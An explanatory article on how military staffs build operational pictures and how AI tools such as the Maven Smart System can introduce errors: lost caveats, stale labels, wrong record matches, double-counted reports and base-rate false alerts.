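# AI-curated operational pictures and sense-making errors in staff work

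## How a military staff builds its picture of a situation

Commanders of large military and police operations rarely see the events they direct. They rely on a picture that their staff assembles from reports, sensor feeds, maps and its own judgements. Software now does part of this work by identifying vehicles in drone footage, joining records that seem to concern the same object, drafting summaries and proposing plans. An operational picture is "AI-curated" when such software helps determine what the commander sees and how it is worded. Understanding what the software changes, and how it can mislead, requires knowing how a staff does the work by hand.

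A staff is the group of officers and assistants who gather information for a commander, work out options and turn decisions into orders. Most Western armies divide it into numbered sections. In an American division, the G-2 handles intelligence on the enemy, terrain and weather. The G-3 runs operations, and the G-4 manages logistics, which covers fuel, ammunition, transport and repair. Fires officers plan artillery and air strikes and work closely with the G-2 and G-3. Other sections handle personnel, future plans and communications, and a chief of staff coordinates them all. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), a manual that newer doctrine has replaced, calls the officers who lead these sections coordinating staff officers and lists special and personal staff officers beside them.

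### From the observer to the briefing slide

Suppose that at 05:40 an infantry observer sees about ten vehicles, some tracked, halted near a river crossing in fog. The observer radios this to a company headquarters, which passes it to the battalion, where a soldier types it into a log. If the log has no field for visibility, the soldier's entry leaves out the fog.

At brigade, an intelligence analyst collates the report, comparing it with others to find matches. A drone filmed eleven vehicles two kilometres away at 05:25, and the analyst has to decide whether they are the same vehicles or a second enemy group. The analyst then assesses what the vehicles represent. Ten or so armoured vehicles is about the strength of a company in many armies, so the analyst writes "mechanised company, possibly preparing to cross". At division, the G-2 adds the company to the map. The G-3 asks which friendly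 units it threatens, the fires officers ask whether they can reach it, and the G-4 asks whether tonight's fuel convoy needs that bridge. The commander finally reads one line on a slide: "Enemy company at northern crossing, likely to cross within 24 hours."

The observer never mentioned a company or an intention to cross, and the words "about" and "some" and the mention of fog have dropped out, though nobody in this chain has lied or been careless. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) sets out how U.S. Army doctrine describes such changes. Data are raw observations. They become information when someone puts them in context, knowledge when someone analyses what they imply for the operation, and understanding when a person grasps how the parts of the situation relate to each other well enough to act.

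Timing also affects the picture, because a headquarters runs on a fixed daily cycle of meetings called the "battle rhythm". The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) gives a sample day in which the whole staff changes shift at 06:00, the commander receives a situation update at 08:00, the targeting board meets at 10:00 and a second update follows at noon. On that schedule, a report that came in at 05:40 would arrive twenty minutes before the people who took it went off duty.

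Some of the compression is deliberate, and the Army teaches it. The same guide recommends a three-column drill for finding the "so what" of any fact. In its example, the first column records that a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel, and the second that the brigade can therefore manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. The third recommends requesting 400,000 gallons more and setting a limit of advance in case the fuel does not come. A busy commander mostly needs the recommendation, but anyone who hears only that is relying on a consumption rate that somebody else assumed.

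### The planning process

When a new mission arrives, the staff feeds its reports into a formal procedure, the military decision-making process. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook from the Army's lessons-learned centre, describes it as a systematic way for staffs to solve problems and prepare for a commander's decision. It has seven steps, and the crossing report changes a little at each one. Each section brings a "running estimate" to the process, a continuously updated file of the facts and assumptions that matter to that section.

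| Step | What the staff does | What happens to the crossing report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | Gathers orders, maps and running estimates; plans its own time | Selection: the report counts only if someone has entered it in an estimate |
| 2. Mission analysis | Sets out tasks, facts, assumptions and likely enemy actions | Interpretation: ten vehicles acquire a unit type and a probable purpose |
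| 3. Course of action development | Drafts several candidate plans | Selection: planners design around the enemy moves they take seriously |
| 4. Course of action analysis | Plays each plan through against the expected enemy | Interpretation: an officer acting as the enemy decides when the company crosses |
| 5. Course of action comparison | Scores the plans against set criteria | Compression: the crossing becomes part of a score for risk |
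| 6. Course of action approval | Briefs the commander, who chooses | Compression: a line on a slide |
| 7. Orders production | Writes and issues the order | Selection: subordinate units receive a task and a location, without the observer's doubts |

Staffs may go back to earlier steps as they learn more, but they have little time to do so. Under the Army's rule of thumb, a headquarters keeps at most one third of the time before execution for its own planning and leaves the rest to subordinate units, so a day's notice gives it at most eight hours. Staffs also fall short of the manual in practice. Kuczynski's handbook exists because observers at the Army's training centres kept seeing staffs carry out the process badly.

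Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, treat this narrowing as the purpose of the procedure. Much detail flows up from the field, and short, selected guidance flows down. They cite research on information overload in which extra information improved decisions up to a point and worsened them beyond it, so a staff that passed everything on would serve its commander badly. They criticize how staffs do the filtering. Planners reconcile and reformat spreadsheets by hand, which introduces mistakes and delay, and separate computer systems slow the sharing of information between sections. Matei and Reed want software to take over much of this work. That would move the filtering elsewhere, but someone would still have to decide what is relevant.

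### The common operational picture

This work produces the common operational picture, a shared display of forces, events and assessments that a headquarters works from. It may be a digital map on a wall of screens, a paper map with pins, or a written report. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operating Policy* (2024) defines the picture as a "single identical display of relevant information" that more than one command shares. The policy describes the picture for a whole theatre of war as one that regional commands have "consolidated, curated, and managed".

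The rules for maintaining such a display show that each symbol results from many decisions, though it is easy to mistake the display for a photograph. The most detailed public rules are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008), which later editions have replaced.

Commanders first decide what appears in the picture. Much of it comes from automatic feeds such as radar and position trackers. A person has to type in a voice report like the observer's, and the 2008 instruction ranks manual entry as the least preferred method because it takes labour and usually adds delay. Commands may restrict manual entries to the most operationally significant items, which might exclude a report of ten vehicles in fog.

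The analyst then labels the object. The instruction's categories include friendly, neutral, suspect, hostile and unknown, and the label can also affect how old the information may be. The desired limit for aircraft is three minutes whatever the category, but for conventional land forces it is four hours for a friendly unit, two hours for an unknown one and 24 hours for a suspect or hostile one. If the analyst labels the vehicles at the crossing "unknown", the symbol passes its limit at 07:40, before the commander's morning update. If the analyst labels them "hostile", the same sighting stays current until 05:40 the next day. The choice of label can therefore determine whether the commander sees the vehicles at all, although these limits were desired standards that commanders could override, and the instruction urged extreme caution in deleting anything.

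The instruction also restricts who may alter the picture. Normally only the authority that reported an object may delete it or merge it with another, but designated track managers at a higher level can override this restriction when they have sufficient proof of an error. In an Army command post, a "COP manager" maintains the picture day to day and works for the battle captain, the officer who runs the operations floor. The manager updates unit locations on the digital and paper maps and takes instructions from the command group about which view to show.

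Some entries are estimates rather than observations. The U.S. Army's example checklist for the display includes "known and templated" enemy locations. A templated location is where the staff expects the enemy to be, given the ground and the enemy's usual methods. A reader who misses the distinction will mistake an estimate for a sighting. Colours can also mislead. The U.S. Army's *Developing a common operational picture for sustainment*, an article about the logistics version of the display, asks staffs to define clearly what each colour represents. Without a definition, "amber" for fuel could mean two days' supply to one officer and six hours' to another.

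The Army guide also describes the "common" picture in two ways that are in some tension. Within two consecutive paragraphs, it calls the picture identical for everyone and tailored to the user's requirements. In practice, users filter a shared database, so two headquarters can draw on the same records and see different screens.

### Situational awareness and sense-making

Even with a good display, a commander still needs situational awareness, which is a state of mind. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard account in a 1995 article, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, which describes three levels. At the first, a person perceives the relevant elements, such as vehicles at a crossing. At the second, the person comprehends what they mean together, for instance that they are an enemy company threatening the flank. At the third, the person projects what will happen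 next, such as a crossing after dark. Each level draws on the one below, so someone who never perceived the vehicles cannot project their movement. A person can also perceive every vehicle correctly and still misjudge their purpose.

Endsley distinguished this state of knowledge from the process of reaching it. When information is incomplete, that process can be called sense-making. People form an explanation that fits the information they have and revise it as more arrives. The organisational theorist Karl Weick stressed in *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995) that people in such situations look for a plausible story that lets them carry on, and that plausibility often matters more than accuracy.

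The psychologist Gary Klein, with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman, described this process in *Making Sense of Sensemaking* (2006). A person starts from a few cues and adopts a "frame", which can be a story, a map or a plan. The frame then determines what counts as data. An analyst who thinks the vehicles are preparing to cross will look for bridging equipment and may pay no attention to a recovery truck. If the vehicles turn round and drive away, the analyst can preserve the frame (they are moving to a better crossing point) or question it and look for another (they were a supply column that had lost its way). Both responses are sometimes right. Keeping a frame after one odd report is sensible, since reports are often wrong, but to the analyst it feels much the same as explaining away the truth.

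The symbol on the map display already contains a frame. An officer who comes on shift at 06:00 and sees "hostile mechanised company" starts with the previous shift's explanation and may never learn that there was an alternative.

### Four things that software does

"AI" is too broad a term for the software used in this process. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the word covers so many kinds of military system that a criticism of one often does not apply to another. Decision-support systems, which analyse data and offer assessments a person may accept or reject, go back to the 1970s. Early ones followed hand-written decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from large datasets. For staff work it helps to separate four functions, mainly because people have to check them in different ways.

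An object-detection model marks a shape in an image as a tank and attaches a confidence score. An analyst with access to the image can check whether the shape is a tank, although fog, camouflage and the number of images make this harder.

Software combines the observer's report of ten vehicles and the drone's report of eleven into a record of one group. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide this task into correlation, which matches a new report to an object already on the display, and fusion, which combines everything known about that object into a single track. To check the result, someone has to go back to the separate reports, so the system must keep them and their times.

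*Summarising text.* A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, condenses forty overnight reports into a paragraph. The summary can omit the one important report or include a fabrication, a statement that no source supports. Staff can be sure of catching these errors only by reading the original reports, which the summary was meant to save them from doing.

Software that predicts or recommends might estimate that the company will cross tonight, or rank three ways of stopping it. As Pfaff points out, an operator can check a detected tank against the sensor data but cannot know in advance whether a proposed course of action will work. Even afterward, the outcome is an unreliable measure of the recommendation, because a plan that failed may still have been the best one available.

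Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King to explain why the last function is harder. Identifying a vehicle's type is a puzzle, with a right answer that more data and computing power can bring closer, while the enemy's intention is a mystery that may remain just as uncertain with more data. Commercial products tend to put several functions behind one screen, so users see outputs of very different reliability in the same typeface. One such product is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform that US forces and NATO use to fuse data and plan operations. Another is Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines image analysis, the reading of text feeds, automatic alerts and a box for typed questions, according to a company description that Wood and colleagues report with some caution.

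Pfaff, who watched an American corps experiment with AI tools over four years, expects staffs to spend less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means. He contrasts this with a slow, wholly manual staff that he admits is a straw man, because real headquarters already mix old and new methods. He also warns that the tools can distort a staff's understanding if the model is brittle, the data are biased or officers treat a probability as a certainty. The benefit therefore depends on officers knowing when to doubt the tools, and people can doubt them too much or too little.

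### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists who studied pilots, including Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine gave no warning. For example, the software does not flag a second column under the trees, and an analyst who would once have watched the footage doesn't watch it and misses the column. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine although other evidence contradicts it or a simple check would have exposed the mistake. For example, an officer might post a hostile symbol because the software labelled the vehicles as armour, even though an observer had reported tractors.

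Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. The term comes from Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who found in experiments published in 2015 that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. In a headquarters, an analyst might switch off the detection software after the tractor incident and go back to searching by eye, missing more vehicles than the software did.

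Both definitions depend on how accurate the machine is. An officer who accepts a wrong label from a tool that is right 99 times in 100 may have relied on it reasonably, but the same trust in a tool that is right six times in ten would be automation bias. The officer may not be able to tell the two tools apart.

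## Field use: what AI systems now do in headquarters

Much of the published evidence about AI in headquarters concerns the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the project from the platform, though officials call both Maven. The project covers many kinds of work, including the models that recognise objects in imagery. The platform is the software in which users see those models' output alongside other information.

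Other armed forces have their own systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which Ukrainian forces use to combine and search battlefield data, and Gospel and Lavender, which Israeli forces have used in Gaza to recommend targets and search records of suspected fighters. According to early reports, Israeli operators had only seconds to review each Lavender recommendation. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the pattern of strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. Outsiders know far more about how Maven works than about any of these systems.

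### From sensor feed to map symbol

Before Maven, US analysts had more footage than they could watch. Some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock, and parts of the recordings went unreviewed. The material also sat in separate systems, so an analyst might have to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, told an interviewer in 2026 that people once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. His figures are a recollection, not a measurement, but his complaint is the same one Matei and Reed make about planners and their spreadsheets.

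Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) also lists troop records, logistics and supply chain status. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the project is a source for CSIS, counted 179 data sources feeding the version at US Central Command in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a good deal since.

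The software then has to work out which records belong together. Pfaff describes the usual technique for AI-enabled command systems, "object-based production", in which the system creates one digital object for each person, place or thing and stores whatever anyone learns about it there. An ontology, a fixed set of categories and relationships, lets the software connect one object to another, for instance a vehicle to its unit and the unit to its fuel supply. Once the two sightings at the river crossing were filed under one object, an officer who opened it would see a single enemy company with two supporting reports.

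Joining records also helps with tracking friendly forces. In *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024), Palantir executives said the military had struggled to see where its own units were because position data came from several sources. Maven put those positions on one map and let users layer other datasets over them.

Users mostly work from that map. When a computer-vision model finds a possible target in a video or satellite image, a yellow box appears around it, and a person can confirm or correct the label. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then selects the target and sees a ranked list of aircraft or weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same program. CSIS describes the human check on labels as quick and straightforward but does not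 report how long analysts spend on each label or how often they reject one. Its account relies partly on demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents, which show how the product is meant to work.

### Where the language models sit

Language models came later, through a Palantir layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Maven Threads lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's information, and Maven Logic lets staff build small functions on top of a language model without writing code. Another feature searches a library of disclosure rules to help officers decide which intelligence they may release to allies.

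Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (the US agency that analyses imagery and maps), described a more ambitious use to Manson. A language model can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time. It can also help analysts interpret enemy intentions and develop courses of action. Because the language model works on the output of other models, a tractor that the vision model mislabels as armour becomes part of the pattern. The questions also change from what Pfaff calls puzzles to what Pfaff calls mysteries.

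The language model can be replaced without changing the interface that officers see. Anthropic's Claude powered these functions at first, because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, but when CSIS wrote, it was unclear which of them would reach Maven users. Officers who have learned where one model tends to go wrong cannot assume that its replacement will make the same mistakes.

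### From prototype to standard equipment

In early 2024 Maven was a prototype with a limited number of operators. The contract that Albon reported that May was meant to extend it to thousands of people at five regional and functional commands and on the Joint Staff. A year later it had more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, with the war against Iran driving much of the growth (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Manson said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command now uses it.

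Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Earlier in the year Stanley had described how staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems before anyone could act on a target. Each transfer took time and risked a mistyped coordinate, but it also meant that a person saw the detection again. A single platform removes both the typing and that extra look. Maven is now spreading beyond intelligence work. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among its newer uses.

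Access to Maven has widened quickly in the Marine Corps. The service's 2025 licence covered only certain commands, and only on the military's Secret-level network. According to Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, since 1 October 2026 every command, including the reserves, can obtain accounts on any network its people may use. But only about 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August 2026 training summit, out of an active force of roughly 170,000.

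Maven as a whole processes about six million pages of text a day, according to an official figure Terrill also cites. A person reading one page every two minutes for eight hours would finish 240 pages, so reading a day's volume would take 25,000 people. Much of that text may only be indexed. Even so, staff cannot check work on this scale by reading all the originals, so they have to rely on samples or on noticing that something looks wrong.

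NATO's version of Maven reached initial operating capability, a first usable form, in 2026. It is available to everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of the rollout, told Forces News in *Melting the frozen middle* that generals and admirals support it and that resistance comes from mid-ranking officers who would rather stick with PowerPoint. David calls their attitude dangerous. It might be algorithm aversion, but only if Maven is more reliable than the method these officers prefer, and the interview contains no evidence that it is. Some of them may be slow to change, and others may have seen the software make mistakes.

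The US Army has told its Command and General Staff College, which trains officers of about that rank, to put Maven in the core curriculum.

### How the Marines automated the situation report

A situation report is a unit's regular update to its superiors on its condition and activities. Since 7 July 2026, Marine units have had to submit these reports through the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), an application inside Maven. Previously, each unit wrote a narrative, and the headquarters above it combined these into its own. The U.S. Marine Corps (2026) complained that this was time-consuming and trapped information in separate places.

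Units now enter structured data, meaning values in set fields, on matters such as personnel, equipment readiness and supplies. ODIN fills in some of these fields from existing databases and aggregates the entries into a continuously updated dashboard. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026), the order that introduced the system, also mentions "custom report generation". Neither document explains whether a language model writes those reports or the program inserts numbers into a template. This matters because a language model could make up statements, while a template could only repeat wrong numbers already in the data.

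Suppose a transport company has sixteen trucks and fourteen of them run. In a narrative report, its commander might add that six of the fourteen have tyres that won't last another week. If the form has only a field for available trucks, the dashboard shows fourteen and omits the tyres. This is the same kind of loss as the fog at the river crossing, except that here the form applies to a whole service. Fields also let a headquarters add up trucks across thirty units in seconds and compare today's total with last week's, which is slow and error-prone when the numbers are scattered through paragraphs.

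The two documents don't describe anyone checking the combined result before a commander sees it. Such a check may well exist, since the Corps promised separate instructions for units and left the existing order on situation reports in force until a revised one replaces it. But automation removes an informal check, because an officer who merged six reports by hand had to read all six and might telephone a battalion whose figures looked odd. With automatic aggregation, someone has to be assigned to do this.

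Other reports still contain narrative. Terrill (2026) wrote in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* that ODIN also replaces after-action reviews, but the order still requires active units to send separate after-action reports to the training command within 30 days. Units in combat must also write a monthly chronology, with a signed cover page, by the 15th of the following month. These documents can preserve the remark about the tyres for historians and trainers, but they arrive too late for the commander who is counting on the trucks.

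The Corps calls ODIN its "single source of truth" for operational data, so the quality of the entries matters more. In December 2026, five months after the switch, it ordered the appointment of data stewards for 26 areas of its data. *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship* (Harper, 2026) reports that the stewards must develop and track measures of availability, quality and latency (the delay before data reach a user). If the Corps publishes these measures, readers could use them to judge how stale or incomplete the inputs are, but not whether the software has drawn the right conclusion from them.

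### Intelligence reports from generative AI

Some Marines had used language models for intelligence work before ODIN existed. In April 2025, James O'Donnell reported in *MIT Technology Review* on the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, which sailed around the Pacific for much of 2024. One of its officers used language models to translate and summarise foreign news. Another used AI to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports for commanders. Both found it much faster than working by hand, and one stressed that the Marines still had to validate the sources. The article gives only the users' own impressions, with no count of omissions or fabrications.

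In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the agency had begun to circulate one standardised type of intelligence product that no human handles before it goes out. The Marines had an analyst between the model and the commander who could catch a mistake, but the first person able to notice an error in the agency's product is its reader, who may not have access to the underlying imagery.

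### The 18th Airborne Corps and the cell of twenty

The best-known result about Maven predates most of this expansion. The 18th Airborne Corps, a large Army headquarters that prepares for rapid deployment, began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon in 2020. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said in a 2024 talk reported by MeriTalk that the original purpose was to have software search surveillance data from a wide area for possible targets and pass them digitally to a unit that could fire.

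*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the corps with the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which handled targets that might soon move or disappear. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. The study found that the corps could match the cell's performance with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

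The comparison sets a headquarters in exercises in 2023 and 2024 against one at war two decades earlier. Staff in an exercise do not face much of what makes targeting hard, such as an enemy who hides, jams signals and sets out decoys. The headcount also depends on who is included. The Pentagon relies on contractors to operate Maven, and analysts and engineers at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced its vision models, so the 20 people at the screens depended on the work of many others. The 2,000 may likewise have included many support staff. The reduction in staff is probably still large under any fair count, but the factor of one hundred is less certain than it looks.

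Later accounts have exaggerated the result. Kahn and colleagues cite the same study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed "to accurately target". The passage that CSIS quotes and CSET's own one-sentence summary both describe a saving in people, with the two cells equal in performance or efficiency. Neither gives an error rate. Exercises are a good place to obtain one, because the organisers know what they put on the ground and can compare it with what the staff reported.

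Manson reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in 2024 that soldiers in the same corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, and that Maven's rate could fall below 30 percent in snow. These figures are now old, cover only one type of object, and do not show how many other things the software labelled as tanks. They also do not prove that the corps would have done better without Maven, because a model that recognises 60 percent of tanks across all the footage can find more of them than analysts who recognise 84 percent but have time for only a tenth of it. Still, the figures mean that staff in 2024 had good reason to check each yellow box themselves.

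Staff were set to have less time to examine each decision. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported that the CSET study described an eventual goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The study argued for the software on the grounds that the manual process was inefficient and prone to error, which is fair, but this doesn't establish which process makes more mistakes. Cogbill, the general whose soldiers used Maven, gave the system a "C" in *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association.

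### What users and vendors leave out

A general's grade of "C" stands out because most public statements about Maven come from people with a reason to promote it. Palantir sells the platform, Pentagon officials have to justify its budget, and commands have orders to adopt it. They report numbers of users, pages and targets, or gains in speed. For example, an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Such figures are easy to collect because the software logs them. Counting errors requires someone to find out afterwards what was really there, which in war is often slow, dangerous or impossible.

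Claims about quality can spread without measurements to support them. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but presents no measurement of either. Terrill repeated the sentence in a June 2026 article about ODIN, a tool for situation reports, which raise different problems from targeting.

Official auditors have examined the wider effort more than the operational picture itself. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and headquarters across all the services, a plan in which Maven is now central. It found that the department had no framework to guide the work and had not set concrete goals and tracked progress towards them. Staff also had limited awareness of the lessons of earlier experiments. These management weaknesses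 make it less likely that lessons about errors travel from one command to another, but an officer can't use the findings to judge how far to trust a symbol on the map.

Since then, it has become harder to find out who is responsible. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026 and removed most of its leadership from the public website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople, asked in November who directed the Maven programme, declined to confirm a name.

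## Theory: where errors enter between the source and the briefing

Published accounts of Maven contain few error rates, so they do not show how far a commander can trust the picture on the screen. Tracing how information reaches the screen at least shows what can go wrong. Someone collects a report and a database stores it. Software then matches it with other records, raises alerts, writes summaries and ranks what remains. An error at one stage usually passes to the next unflagged.

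### Gaps and decoys

Fusion software can combine only what someone has collected. If no drone flew over the far bank last night, the map shows nothing there, as it would if the bank were empty. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), written by former intelligence officers, describes a similar problem before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Technical sensors concentrated on air defences in the south, which kept them off other important targets. Collectors also searched for signs of weapons programmes that they already assumed existed. In 2002 an intelligence centre listed in detail what it did not know about those programmes, but analysts did not treat the gaps as a reason to doubt that the programmes were running.

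Detection software can repeat this mistake because it searches for the categories its developers chose. A model trained to find missile launchers can mark launchers and things that resemble them, but it has no label for "the launchers left in the spring".

An enemy can also influence what the sensors pick up. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew one side's strikes away from the real threats. That side lost about half its forces. Talbert admits the details are thin. Decoys may work especially well on software that interprets as well as detects. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models adopt a false input more often when it matches an answer they already favoured. A dummy battery may therefore work best where both the staff and its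 software expect a real one.

### Old records

A database keeps a label until someone changes it. In an illustrative list of 500 sites, every label was correct when an analyst wrote it, but 3 percent of the sites change use each year. After one year, 97 percent of the labels are still right. That falls to 94 percent after two years and 81 percent (0.97 to the seventh power) after seven. About 96 labels are then wrong, ignoring the few sites that have changed back.

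If 1 percent of sites changed each year, 7 percent of seven-year-old labels would be wrong, and at 10 percent a year more than half would be. An average rate can also mislead, because forces that expect an attack tend to move, so the sites a targeting staff cares about most may change fastest.

Software can make an old label look new. A record's date may show when someone last copied it to another system rather than when anyone last looked at the site. A summary written today from a seven-year-old label carries today's date. Outdated information was a problem long before such software. Kerr and colleagues found that US assessments of Iraq's weapons in 2002 relied heavily on information from before late 1998. An outdated record was also at issue in the strike on the school at Minab.

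### Wrong matches and double counting

In the object-based systems that Pfaff describes, a wrong match files information under the wrong object. Merging the ten vehicles in the fog with the eleven in the drone footage hides a company if they are two groups, while keeping them separate adds a company that doesn't exist if they are one. In police work, software might combine two men with the same name and year of birth into one record, with one man's address and the other's convictions. The record would look complete and consistent to anyone who opened it later.

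Automatic matching can also make the same mistake many times. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (2015), a study of software that gathered facts from web pages, examined 20 false statements that the software had accepted. Eight arose because one or two extraction programs made the same error on many pages, and the fusion software treated the repetition as supporting evidence. In three of those eight, the error was attaching a fact to the wrong entity.

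Support from several sources is normally good evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. In another illustrative case, a staff initially estimates a 10 percent chance that a site is hostile, or odds of 1 to 9. A report arrives with a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning it is four times as likely if the site is hostile as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, or 31 percent. A second independent report of the same strength raises the odds to 16 to 9 (64 percent), and a third to 64 to 9 (88 percent).

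But if the second and third reports copy the first, they would have appeared whether or not the site was hostile. Each then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 31 percent. An officer who sees three reports on a screen may be unable to tell which probability applies.

Engineers who work on sensor networks call this error "data incest" or "rumour propagation". In an example from *State Estimation* (2026), two nodes keep exchanging and fusing the same estimate. Their stated uncertainty shrinks towards zero, although neither has received a new measurement. A headquarters could create the same loop if a brigade reported a company at the crossing, division put it in a summary, and the brigade then read the summary as confirmation. According to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), exact fusion requires tracking the pedigree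 of every item through all earlier exchanges. For a staff, that means keeping a record of where each report came from and how it was passed on.

Language models make the loop harder to spot because they reword what they pass on. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested a standard near-duplicate detection method on copied news articles. The method linked 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the versions that three language models had rewritten. A headquarters that removes duplicates by comparing their wording would probably miss many AI-written copies.

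Some models also count the copies as confirmation. Metales and colleagues gave several models false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small model, accepted 21 percent of the claims after one report and 90 percent after three identical reprints. A note explaining that all three came from one wire story lowered phi4's rate only to 82 percent, but it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76 percent to zero. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes a related weakness in two other small models. The prompts stated where each report came from, yet after eight relays of the same evidence the models' answers had drifted by about one unit of log-odds, enough to move a probability of 50 percent to about 73 or 27 percent. Training the models specifically to ignore relays cut the drift by about 90 percent.

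Newer and larger models do much better when told how the reports are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built puzzles with exact Bayesian answers, in which two sources each produced three reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three exact copies from one source nearly the weight of three separate reports.

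The same experiment shows why "count each source once" is a poor general rule. Two analysts watching one drone feed share its blind spots but can still make separate mistakes, so the second opinion has some value. When Shao and colleagues set the correlation between the accuracy of reports from one source at 0.3, a second agreeing report was worth about half as much as an independent one, and a third agreeing report about a sixth as much. When reports attributed to one source actually had independent errors, telling the two strongest models to count each source once made their answers worse, because they discarded real evidence.

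All this assumes that the model knows how the reports are related. In a headquarters it may not have that information, and it may still weigh the reports wrongly when it does. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models gave too much credit to several reports of one medical trial even when they could recognise the shared origin. Asking more AI agents may not help either, because agents built on the same model or reading the same documents can make the same mistake.

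### False alerts

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if what it searches for is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sites are hostile. A detector that catches 90 percent of the hostile sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would produce 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
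| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or 15 percent, are correct. An officer who has heard that the detector "catches 90 percent" could easily assume that each alert is 90 percent likely to be correct. The officer would be ignoring the base rate, which here is one site in a hundred.

The detector is still useful because it cuts the search from 10,000 sites to 585, and a flagged site is about 15 times as likely to be hostile as one picked at random. The danger is that someone will plot each alert as a red symbol without checking it.

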